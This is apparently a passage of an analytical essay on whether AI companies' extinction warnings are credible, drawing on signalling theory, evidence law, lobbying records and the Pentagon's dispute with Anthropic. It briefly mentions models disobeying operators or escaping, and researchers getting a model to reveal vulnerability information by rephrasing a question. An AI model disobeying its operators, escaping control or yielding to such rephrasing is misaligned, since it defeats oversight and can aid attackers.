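When the danger is 0.2, the company doesn't exaggerate, because the only exaggeration available is too large. It wants a response of 0.3. Saying "low" gets it 0.15, which is 0.15 too lenient, but saying "high" gets it 0.65, which is 0.35 too strict.

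The company can't use a third message, because each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 in this case. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale, but three would need a total length of more than 1.2. With a bias of 0.05 the company could use up to three messages, and with a bias of 0.01 up to seven. For a bias of *b*, the cut between two messages is at ½ × (1 − 4*b*), which reaches zero when *b* is 0.25. At that bias or above, the government learns nothing from what the company says.

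With a bias of 0.1, cheap talk still cuts the government's average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 if it hears nothing to 0.031 if it hears one of the two messages. But "low" is much more precise than "high". The company says "high" 70% of the time, so hearing it raises the government's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.65, while "low" cuts it to 0.15. If Anthropic is biased in this direction, Dario Amodei's 25% is best read as a vague "high".

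### Which way the speaker leans

Now suppose the company wants a response 0.1 more lenient than the government's best one. The same calculation, with the 0.1 subtracted, puts the cut at 0.7. Dean's general formula for a sender who leans this way gives the same answer. The alarm now covers a narrower range than the other message, so it is the more precise of the two.

| | Company wants stricter rules | Company wants laxer rules |
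|---|---|---|
| Danger when it says "low" | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Government's response to "low" | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Danger when it says "high" | 0.3 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Government's response to "high" | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Chance that danger exceeds 0.9, after "high" | 1 in 7 | 1 in 3 |

Before any message, the chance that the danger exceeds 0.9 is 1 in 10. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that the danger exceeds 0.9, the word "high" has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 from a company that wants stricter rules and 4.5 from one that wants laxer rules. The warning is therefore three times as strong when it comes from the second company, though neither company gives up anything by sending it. Critics who think AI companies want rules to shut out competitors place them in the left-hand column, and critics who think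 the companies want to be left alone place them in the right.

A government that can't tell which way a company leans can still learn from what it says. If the two directions are equally likely, a company that wants stricter rules says "high" when the true value is above 0.4, and one that wants laxer rules says "high" when it is above 0.6. The government responds to "high" with 0.74, which is between the two responses in the table. Oddly, its average squared error is slightly lower than when it knows the bias, 0.026 instead of 0.031, because both cutoffs are nearer the middle of the scale.

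When listeners suspect a speaker of exaggerating, their doubt undermines an honest alarm more than an honest reassurance. John Morgan and Phillip Stocken studied listeners who are unsure of the speaker's bias. According to a summary by Blume and colleagues, they found that speakers who share the listener's aims can reveal the level of what they are reporting exactly when it is low, but not when it is high. An AI company that honestly feared a catastrophe would have this problem if legislators suspected it of hype.

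The law of evidence has long treated admissions in a similar way. Courts generally refuse to hear second-hand reports of what someone said, because the absent speaker can't be cross-examined. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception for a statement so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true". The test is whether a reasonable person who thought the statement false would have made it, not whether it ended up costing the speaker anything.

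The US Supreme Court explained the limits of this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). According to FindLaw's text of the ruling, police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted transporting it but said it belonged to a man named Williamson. The court held that the part of a confession that incriminates the speaker doesn't make the other parts more believable. Mixing truth with falsehood is an effective way to lie, and Harris might have received a shorter sentence for naming a bigger criminal.

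A listener can divide a catastrophe warning in the same way. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence seems to be against his employer's interest. If a company follows such an admission with a claim to be more careful than its rivals, the admission doesn't make that claim more credible. The court also said that only context shows whether a statement harms the speaker. "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment" may sound neutral, but it could lead the police to a murder weapon. Similarly, "our model is dangerous" may sound like an admission but attract investors looking for a powerful product.

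In criminal cases, the rule also requires circumstances that support the statement. According to a note from North Dakota Courts, the federal version has since December 2024 required judges to consider how the speaker came to make the statement and any other evidence for or against it. Someone weighing an AI warning should do the same, since even an admission against interest may be mistaken.

Political scientists have applied similar reasoning to advisers. In 1985 Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may do better with biased than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation can't.

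Suppose one new AI model in five is dangerous. A neutral adviser correctly judges 80% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. If this adviser calls a model dangerous, the chance that it is rises from 20% to 50%. An adviser with close ties to the industry objects to only 40% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. If this adviser objects, the chance of danger rises from 20% to 83%. The industry adviser's approval is less reassuring, since it leaves a 13% chance of danger, compared with 6% after the neutral adviser's.

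A speaker can be credible about which of two risks is greater even when they aren't credible about how great either one is. Sobel describes work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh on a sender who knows about several matters. Such a sender may be believed when ranking them, because exaggerating one means playing down another. An AI company might credibly tell a government that its models pose more risk of cyberattacks than of biological weapons, provided that rules on either would burden it equally. The 2023 extinction statement also made a comparison, by placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But its signatories from AI companies had a much bigger stake in AI than in the other two, so this argument gives little reason to believe their comparison.

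### One warning, two audiences

A public warning reaches investors and regulators at the same time, and the company may want them to believe different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when addressing two audiences at once makes a speaker more or less honest.

Suppose a model is either dangerous or safe, and only the company knows which. The table gives two invented numbers for each audience, the first for a dangerous model and the second for a safe one. Each number shows how much the company gains if that audience believes the truth rather than the opposite, so a negative number means the company would gain by lying. When the company speaks to an audience privately, that audience can believe it only if both numbers are positive. When it speaks to both audiences publicly, only their combined total for each type of model matters.

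| Situation | Investors | Regulators | Total in public | Who can believe the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors matter little | +1 / −1 | +3 / +2 | +4 / +1 | Regulators anywhere, investors only in public |
| Investors matter a lot | +6 / −6 | +3 / +2 | +9 / −4 | Regulators, but only in private |
| Investors and regulators pull in opposite directions | +6 / −3 | −4 / +4 | +2 / +1 | Both, but only in public |

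In all three rows, investors take danger as a sign of power and pay more for a model they think is dangerous, so the company is tempted to tell them that a safe model is dangerous. In the top two rows, the company wants regulation to fit the facts, because needless rules are expensive and an accident would be worse. When investors matter little to the company, it tells the truth in public because regulators are listening. Investors can then trust a public warning, though they would have been wise to doubt the same warning in a private meeting. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

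When investors matter a lot, their presence ruins the company's credibility with regulators. The company would gain 4 overall by publicly calling a safe model dangerous, so nobody can learn anything from a public warning. It could still tell regulators the truth in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this case subversion. A company that is about to sell shares, as Anthropic was in September 2026, has more at stake with investors than usual, which could move it from the first row to the second.

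Subversion can also suppress warnings. If danger frightened investors away, their entries in the second row would become −6 and +6, and the company would publicly deny a danger it would privately admit to regulators. Jacob Coxon's account of what executives say in private fits this pattern.

In the bottom row, a company speaking privately would exaggerate the danger to investors and deny it to regulators, who might impose rules it doesn't want, so neither could believe it. When it speaks publicly to both, the two temptations offset each other and its claim can be believed, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. This works in the example because investment is worth 6 to the company if its model is powerful and 3 if it isn't, while the rules reduce its payoff by 4 either way. If the investment were worth the same in both cases, the company would nearly always gain by making the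 same claim whatever the truth.

Even when a company's public statements could be believed, it may prefer to be vague. Suppose that, without a clear message, investors would back the company and regulators would leave it alone. In the bottom row, the company would then earn 6 from vagueness and 2 from honesty if its model was dangerous, and 4 from vagueness and 1 from honesty if it was safe. A statement that stresses both huge benefits and grave risks, like the one Anthropic's spokesperson gave after Hubinger's post, might serve this purpose, but a company that believed in both would also say this.

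In laboratory games, Battaglini and Makarov (*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*) found that adding a second receiver changed what senders told the first. Senders also conveyed more information in games where honesty can, in theory, be sustained.

### Claims that others can check

A company has less freedom when it makes a claim that outsiders can check. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who can withhold information but can't lie about it, and found that their silence can be very revealing.

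Suppose a safety test grades models from 1 to 4, with 4 the safest and each grade equally likely, and everyone knows which companies have taken it. Each company wants to look safe and can either publish its grade or hide it. If no company published, listeners would assume the average grade of 2.5, so companies with a 3 or a 4 would gain by publishing. Listeners would then assume that the silent companies averaged 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish too. Only companies with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and listeners could infer their grade from their silence.

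This reasoning fails if listeners don't know whether the company has any results to hide. It also fails if the company has other reasons not to publish, such as to avoid helping hackers or competitors. Sobel points out that the sender and receiver must also agree on which results are better. An AI company may want to look safe to regulators but powerful to investors, so if it doesn't publish a test of its model's hacking ability, the results may have been either alarming or disappointing.

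Some facts can be checked in only one direction. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove that she plays at or above a certain level by performing, but can't prove that she plays no better, because she might be holding back. Similarly, a company can show that its model can break into a computer by letting outside experts watch it do so, but it can't fully prove that the model is unable to, because a different test might have revealed the ability. A warning that a model already has a dangerous ability is therefore easier to prove than a reassurance that it doesn't.

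Several other parts of a catastrophe warning could be checked. An assessor could use logs to confirm that a model had disobeyed its operators, and accounts to see how much computing power a company gives its safety researchers. Board minutes and internal forecasts would be better evidence of what executives believe, since they record what executives told one another in private. If a company hints at frightening results but won't show them even to an assessor sworn to secrecy, listeners can reasonably suspect that the results are weaker than it implies.

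Most warnings center on a claim that no document or demonstration can prove, such as that a future system has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Listeners therefore depend on the speaker's motives and on any discomfort the speaker would feel about lying.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, examines senders who can lie but bear a cost for it, through conscience or the risk of exposure. In *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026), the cost comes from departing from an internal standard that outsiders can't see, such as an auditor's private risk score. Bertomeu finds that even a small cost of this sort can let a receiver work out nearly the whole truth, although the reports become more and more inflated. An AI company's executives might be similarly reluctant to depart from their own safety team's assessment, especially if hundreds of colleagues had read it.

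Inflation is harmless only while stronger words are available. Bertomeu notes that when the scale of possible messages has a top, senders in Kartik's model can reveal low levels, but those at high levels all send the maximum message. For catastrophe warnings, the top of the scale is human extinction. If companies tend to exaggerate, a moderately worried company and a terrified one may both warn of extinction, and a listener won't be able to tell them apart by what they say.

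## Whether warnings bring regulation the companies do not want

As the earlier example of a company advising a government showed, a catastrophe warning is stronger evidence from a company that wants laxer rules than from one that wants stricter ones. Defenders of the AI companies assume that the companies want laxer rules. They argue that a business that tells legislators its product might kill everyone is inviting expensive regulation, so it must believe what it says. Critics think the leading companies would welcome stricter rules.

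The defenders' argument depends on how likely legislators are to act on a company's call for regulation. Suppose a rule would cost a company 40 and being believed is worth 30 to it. If the company's public support raises the chance of the rule passing by 5 percentage points, that support costs it 2 on average. A company that did not believe its own warning would still accept that loss to gain 30, and would keep quiet only if its support raised the chance by more than 75 points. General calls for regulation are therefore close to cheap talk. A company reveals more when it backs or fights a particular bill that is a few votes or one signature away from becoming law.

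### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its leading firms shape rules for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, described his fear of what AI was becoming.

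Others had said much the same about the whole industry. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". The same month, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were creating fear of human extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source".

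The argument starts from the premise that safety rules burden small companies more than large ones. A safety audit costs roughly the same whoever pays for it. If it cost $5 million, that would be a tenth of the annual revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. It would be less than a hundredth of one per cent for Anthropic, whose revenue had reached a pace of $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

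Amodei answered this on X that month. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. His answer is convincing for start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but less so for a well-funded company trying to catch up with Anthropic, which would come under the rules at about the time it became a serious rival.

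Open-weight developers, who publish the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can download and run it, have a different problem. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for them, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he also argues that the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on servers it controls, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A power to reverse releases would therefore favour companies that keep their models closed, whether or not anyone intended that. The rule might still be sensible if a dangerous model is worse when nobody can recall it.

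Another premise is that leading firms help write the rules, which is largely true. Anthropic published its own legislative proposal alongside Amodei's essay and promised substantial money to promote it. But legislators have few other sources of expertise on how frontier models work, and the companies don't all ask for the same thing. In California, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on the same bills.

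The last premise is that warnings bring the companies protection. They had brought very little in Washington by late 2026. Congress had not created the licensing system Altman requested in 2023, and Sacks, who thought the warnings self-serving, had spent much of the time since then in the White House. Warnings may even have hurt the companies by frightening the public. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei had fuelled hostility to AI, which contributes to opposition to the data centres the industry needs. Amodei replied that the cause was mainly a crisis of trust, not warnings by him or other AI leaders.

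A company could have hoped for protective rules in 2023 and miscalculated, so the poor results don't disprove that motive. But they make it harder to explain why a company with only that motive would still be issuing warnings three years later.

Kahn accepts that big restaurant chains probably comply with food-safety rules more easily than small ones, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison slightly overstates how well competition survives regulation, because opening a restaurant is cheap. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies could attempt it even without rules, so rules would add less protection for established companies than the critics suppose.

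If every premise of the capture argument is true, a company has a reason to issue warnings it doesn't believe, but a company that does believe them would also want rules. The argument therefore makes a warning weaker evidence that the company believes it, but not evidence that the company disbelieves it. Sacks himself doesn't always treat Amodei as a fraud. In the August exchange he complained that Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", which treats the belief as sincere.

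Geoffrey Hinton offered himself as a counterexample to Ng, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His case shows that a person can hold these fears without having a company to protect, but it doesn't show whether the people who run AI companies share them.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Other critics think the companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation. They argue that while legislators worry about a future superintelligence, they neglect discrimination by automated systems, fake images and other harms that AI already causes. The journal Nature took this view in a June 2023 editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had raised a similar objection to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

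This is nearly the reverse of the capture argument, since here the company wants fewer rules instead of more. Both arguments could be true of a company that wanted strict rules for hypothetical future models, which would hinder its challengers, and lax rules for the products it sells today.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the public is distracted in this way. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which stopped them from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or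 about its benefits. Participants then rated how much various risks worried them.

The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. If companies hoped their warnings would distract the public from immediate harms, these results suggest they would fail.

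A survey participant can rate every risk highly, but a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software. Legislators also hear from lobbyists privately and repeatedly over several years, whereas the participants read only a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not show whether either difference affects which bills are written and passed.

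In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm from very large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His office said at the time that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, including some on deepfakes, watermarks and the protection of children and workers. In California, the debate about catastrophe evidently didn't stop legislators from dealing with present harms, though nobody can know how many more bills they would have passed without it.

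### What OpenAI asked legislators for

Altman invited regulation most clearly on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. He told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke licences. OpenAI, whose models then led the field, would have been among the first to need a licence. A few days later he wrote on X that regulatory capture was bad and that the rules should spare small start-ups and open-source models below the threshold.

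Yet OpenAI had already lobbied against some regulation. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 model as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. That classification would have brought legal duties on safety and transparency.

SB 1047 was a harder test, because legislators were close to passing it. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety plans for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut it down. It would also have let California's attorney general sue them. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation, drive talent out of the state and regulate matters better left to the federal government. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote in response that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation,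 but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

A preference for federal rules could explain that decision, but not OpenAI's later positions. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of state rules and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, although he had asked for very similar licences two years earlier.

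Altman may have stopped believing the warning, may never have believed it, or may have come to fear losing to China more than the release of unlicensed models. Whatever the reason, anyone who treated his 2023 testimony as a costly signal has reason to discount most of it, because OpenAI never had to operate under the licensing rule and later opposed similar rules.

OpenAI's opposition to regulation could have made its warnings more credible, since a company that wants laxer rules has less reason to exaggerate danger. But Altman's warnings became less clear over the same period. By July 2026 he was calling the odds of extinction "very low", which a company that wanted laxer rules would say whether or not it was worried.

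### What Anthropic asked legislators for

Anthropic first responded to SB 1047 in July 2024, saying it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It objected in particular to letting the state penalise a developer for poor safety practices before any disaster had happened. Legislators adopted several of its suggestions and removed much of that power. In August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, says the company publicly opposed the bill, which is roughly right for July but leaves out the August letter.

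In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic was one of them, but it was already publishing a safety framework and reports on its models, so complying probably added little burden. A company in its position that did not believe its own warnings could have endorsed the law just as easily. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already made similar commitments to the federal government or under a European code of practice.

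Amodei went much further in the June 2026 essay. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a threshold of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Amodei compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He added that the law would need safeguards against political favouritism, and that much stricter measures might be needed if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

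Amodei was thus asking the government to intervene before any harm occurred, which Anthropic had resisted in 2024. He says that nobody knew then what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. His main example of what had changed is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. This explanation is reasonable, but the dates also fit a less flattering one, that Anthropic changed its position once it could easily afford the testing. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion by June 2026.

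The table compares the rules that the two companies supported or resisted.

| Rule | Position | Would it have bound the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licences for the most capable models, 2023 | Altman asked for them | Yes, but Congress did not create them |
| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic sought changes, then leaned in favour | Yes, both companies |
| Federal approval before release, 2025 | Altman opposed it | Yes |
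| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count instead | Yes, but much of it matched what they already did |
| Outside tests, with power to block release, 2026 | Anthropic proposed it | Yes, and it could stop a finished product |

Of the measures companies have supported, Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cost its backer the most if enacted. Anthropic can't be sure that its own models would pass, and a failure could delay a product worth billions. A company that wanted rules only to keep rivals out would do better to ask for requirements it was certain to meet, such as publishing more paperwork. Still, the proposal was a long way from becoming law when Amodei made it, so the expected cost was much smaller than the potential one. If Congress came close to passing such a law, Anthropic's conduct would be more revealing than the essay.

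### Campaign money on both sides

Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also funded groups that try to influence who writes AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who favour light national regulation over a patchwork of state laws. Its backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models that resembles SB 53. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

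Brockman spent his own money, so the spending is evidence about one of OpenAI's most senior people and only indirectly about the company. It paid for a campaign against a law that would have bound OpenAI. Someone who fears a catastrophe might oppose that law because they think a state law is useless, but opposition is more likely from someone who isn't very worried.

Anthropic's donation was a sunk cost, but a small one. By Kahn's figures, the company's revenue at the end of 2025 was running at a little under $9.3 billion a year, so $20 million was less than a day's sales. A company that cared only about its reputation, or about rules that suited it, could easily have spent as much. The donation may have hurt Anthropic more politically than financially, because it put the company in open conflict with a well-financed group close to its largest rival.

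### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The most expensive penalty that any government has imposed on a frontier company arose from a contract dispute. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials asked the company to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

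Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until the 27th to drop the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth also designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts for fear of spying or sabotage. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

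Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. She also noted that the department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic, which it supposedly considered a saboteur, and had written at one point that "we are very close here". She struck down the designation made under one of the laws, along with the wider bans.

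The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. The majority thought the designation was a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

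The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully, but neither court's account makes extinction warnings the cause of the designation. The appeals court, which declined to suspend the designation in April, said in its order that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Lawfare summarises the government's own case as distrust of the company and fear of undisclosed guardrails. Reuters describes Judge Lin's finding broadly, as retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, but the speech she discusses in her introduction is the company's criticism of the department's views on how to use AI. The government's file included a long essay by Amodei from January 2026, but the passages she cites are about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

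Amodei's public fear that AI might end humanity did not stop the Defense Department from buying Anthropic's product. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, a year after he signed the extinction statement. The department later cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. The trouble began when the company tried to limit what the department could do with Claude.

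The blacklisting therefore does not prove that catastrophe warnings are costly, but it is better evidence about Anthropic's narrower belief that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei had told officials this, and Anthropic kept to that position after hearing exactly what the penalty would be. A company that privately thought Claude reliable enough would have found it easier to sign, although it might also have refused on principle or to avoid losing staff.

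### The restrictions on Anthropic's models in summer 2026

Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June 2026 after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Media reports cited in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) trace the ban to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. The researchers found they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took this finding to the White House.

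Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter that described the ability as normal in any model built to write secure code. By August, Kahn was describing the restriction as temporary.

According to these reports, officials were responding to a test of one specific model, not to anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. Anthropic's warnings may still have played some part. The company had spent months saying publicly that models of this class could break into important computer systems, and an official who had heard that might well have taken Amazon's finding more seriously. Anthropic's existing feud with the administration may also have mattered. Hegseth celebrated the restriction online as proof that he had been right to throw the company out.

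The episode also suggests what Anthropic would risk under its own proposal, since cybersecurity is one of the four areas in which Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model. When the government did something similar, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. A company could sincerely want the government to have this power and still object to this use of it, though a critic could call that hypocrisy. Amodei's version requires a third-party assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, and Chris Wysopal, a security executive who signed the letter, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials had decided.

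### Anthropic's warning to investors about political backlash

In the filing for its share offering, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its engagement with policymakers and its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Possible consequences included investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Business Standard had reported on 2 October that the prospectus listed lost revenue and damage to the company's reputation among the dangers of government hostility (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

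The filing doesn't name Trump, but Axios thought the subtext was clear, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that its positions and its executives' statements had already attracted criticism from influential political figures. Sacks's attack in October 2025 is one example, and it was a response to talk about the dangers of AI. On its own, though, it brought Anthropic little more than bad publicity.

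The larger conflicts the company lists stem at least partly from other causes. They include the Pentagon case, the possible return of export controls, a consumer-protection inquiry and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the filing's warning that the Pentagon dispute could do the company "significant reputational harm" whichever side wins in court.

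The filing groups positions on "AI regulation and safety" together, so a reader can't tell how much of the risk comes from warning about extinction and how much from backing state laws, funding candidates or refusing a military contract. Companies also have a legal reason to list any danger they can think of. The passage is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers considered a backlash plausible, but weaker evidence of how much the company expects to lose.

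Anthropic told investors that it has supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expects to continue. By October 2026 it had faced a blacklisting and an export restriction, which would have given it good reason to soften its safety positions if it had adopted them only to win favourable rules from Washington. Its persistence is therefore some evidence of sincerity. That evidence is weaker if going quiet would lose Anthropic staff and customers, some of whom may have chosen it because of those positions.

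## Whether warnings drive customers and investors away or attract them

Most companies would lose customers by announcing that their product might kill people. If the same is true of AI companies, one that doesn't believe its own warnings has a commercial reason not to issue them. Critics think AI is different because warning that it is dangerous advertises how powerful it is. The media scholar Michael Serazio writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

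A listener learns much more from a warning if the critics are wrong and warnings repel buyers rather than attract them. Suppose 90% of companies that fear a catastrophe say so. If warnings repel buyers, perhaps only 10% of companies without that fear issue them, which gives a warning a likelihood ratio of 9. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that a company feared a catastrophe would be 90% sure after hearing its warning. If warnings attract buyers, perhaps 60% of the unafraid companies issue them. The ratio is then 1.5, and the listener would be only 60% sure, even if that company never considered sales.

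### The sales-pitch argument

Serazio argues that AI companies have to keep selling a vision of the future because they spend enormous sums on models before anyone knows whether the models will make money. Investors who fund the most valuable companies in history expect them to be building the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could end humanity sounds like the most powerful of all. An executive who fears that the next model will kill everyone makes a bigger claim about its power than one who promises that it will be impressive, but sounds less like a salesman because the claim seems reluctant. Newspapers also repeat the warning for free. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly argues that predictions of disaster "generate press and impress potential investors".

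Critics call this *criti-hype*, a word that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mostly describing academics and journalists who repeated a company's boasts in a critical tone. Someone who warns that an app can control its users' minds, for example, is repeating what its makers would like advertisers to believe. Vice later interviewed Vinsel for a podcast that applied the idea to AI. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) extends the word to people inside the companies. The critics Vinsel described had nothing to sell and promoted the companies by mistake, but Evan Hubinger's employer was about to sell shares.

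Seymour adds that the danger gives the companies a reason to exist. On this reasoning, if someone is going to build the technology anyway, conscientious people should build it before worse ones do, and they will need a great deal of money. The warning therefore gives investors a reason to fund the companies, even though it seems to be a reason to stop.

The sales-pitch argument combines three claims: that listeners take danger as a sign of power, that this impression raises sales or share prices, and that companies issue warnings for that purpose. Serazio doesn't insist on the third, saying that the warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not", and that the same message can be both alarmist and advertising. Seymour doesn't doubt that Hubinger and Jacob Coxon speak in good faith.

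In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng lists several cynical motives for catastrophe warnings, including the hope that investors will think a technology able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". But he also describes how people might drift into exaggeration. Someone says something mildly alarming, gets attention and praise, says something more alarming, and then feels obliged to stay consistent. Even though this person never planned to advertise anything, a listener should still discount what they end up saying, because the same rewards could have led someone with much weaker fears to say the same thing.

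### Whether danger makes people want the product

Customers can try an AI model, so they have little need to infer its power from its danger. A law firm that tests Claude on its own documents for a week will learn more about its usefulness than from any forecast about superintelligence. Danger and usefulness also don't always go together, since a model could be excellent at hacking and poor at bookkeeping.

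Investors are more likely to draw the inference because they are buying a share of profits from models that don't exist yet. The wording of a warning may also matter to them. Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher, argued in a briefing for SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) that attributing human capabilities to AI models leads investors and customers to overestimate them. By that reasoning, "our model escaped" would appeal to investors more than "our security software failed", even when both describe the same event.

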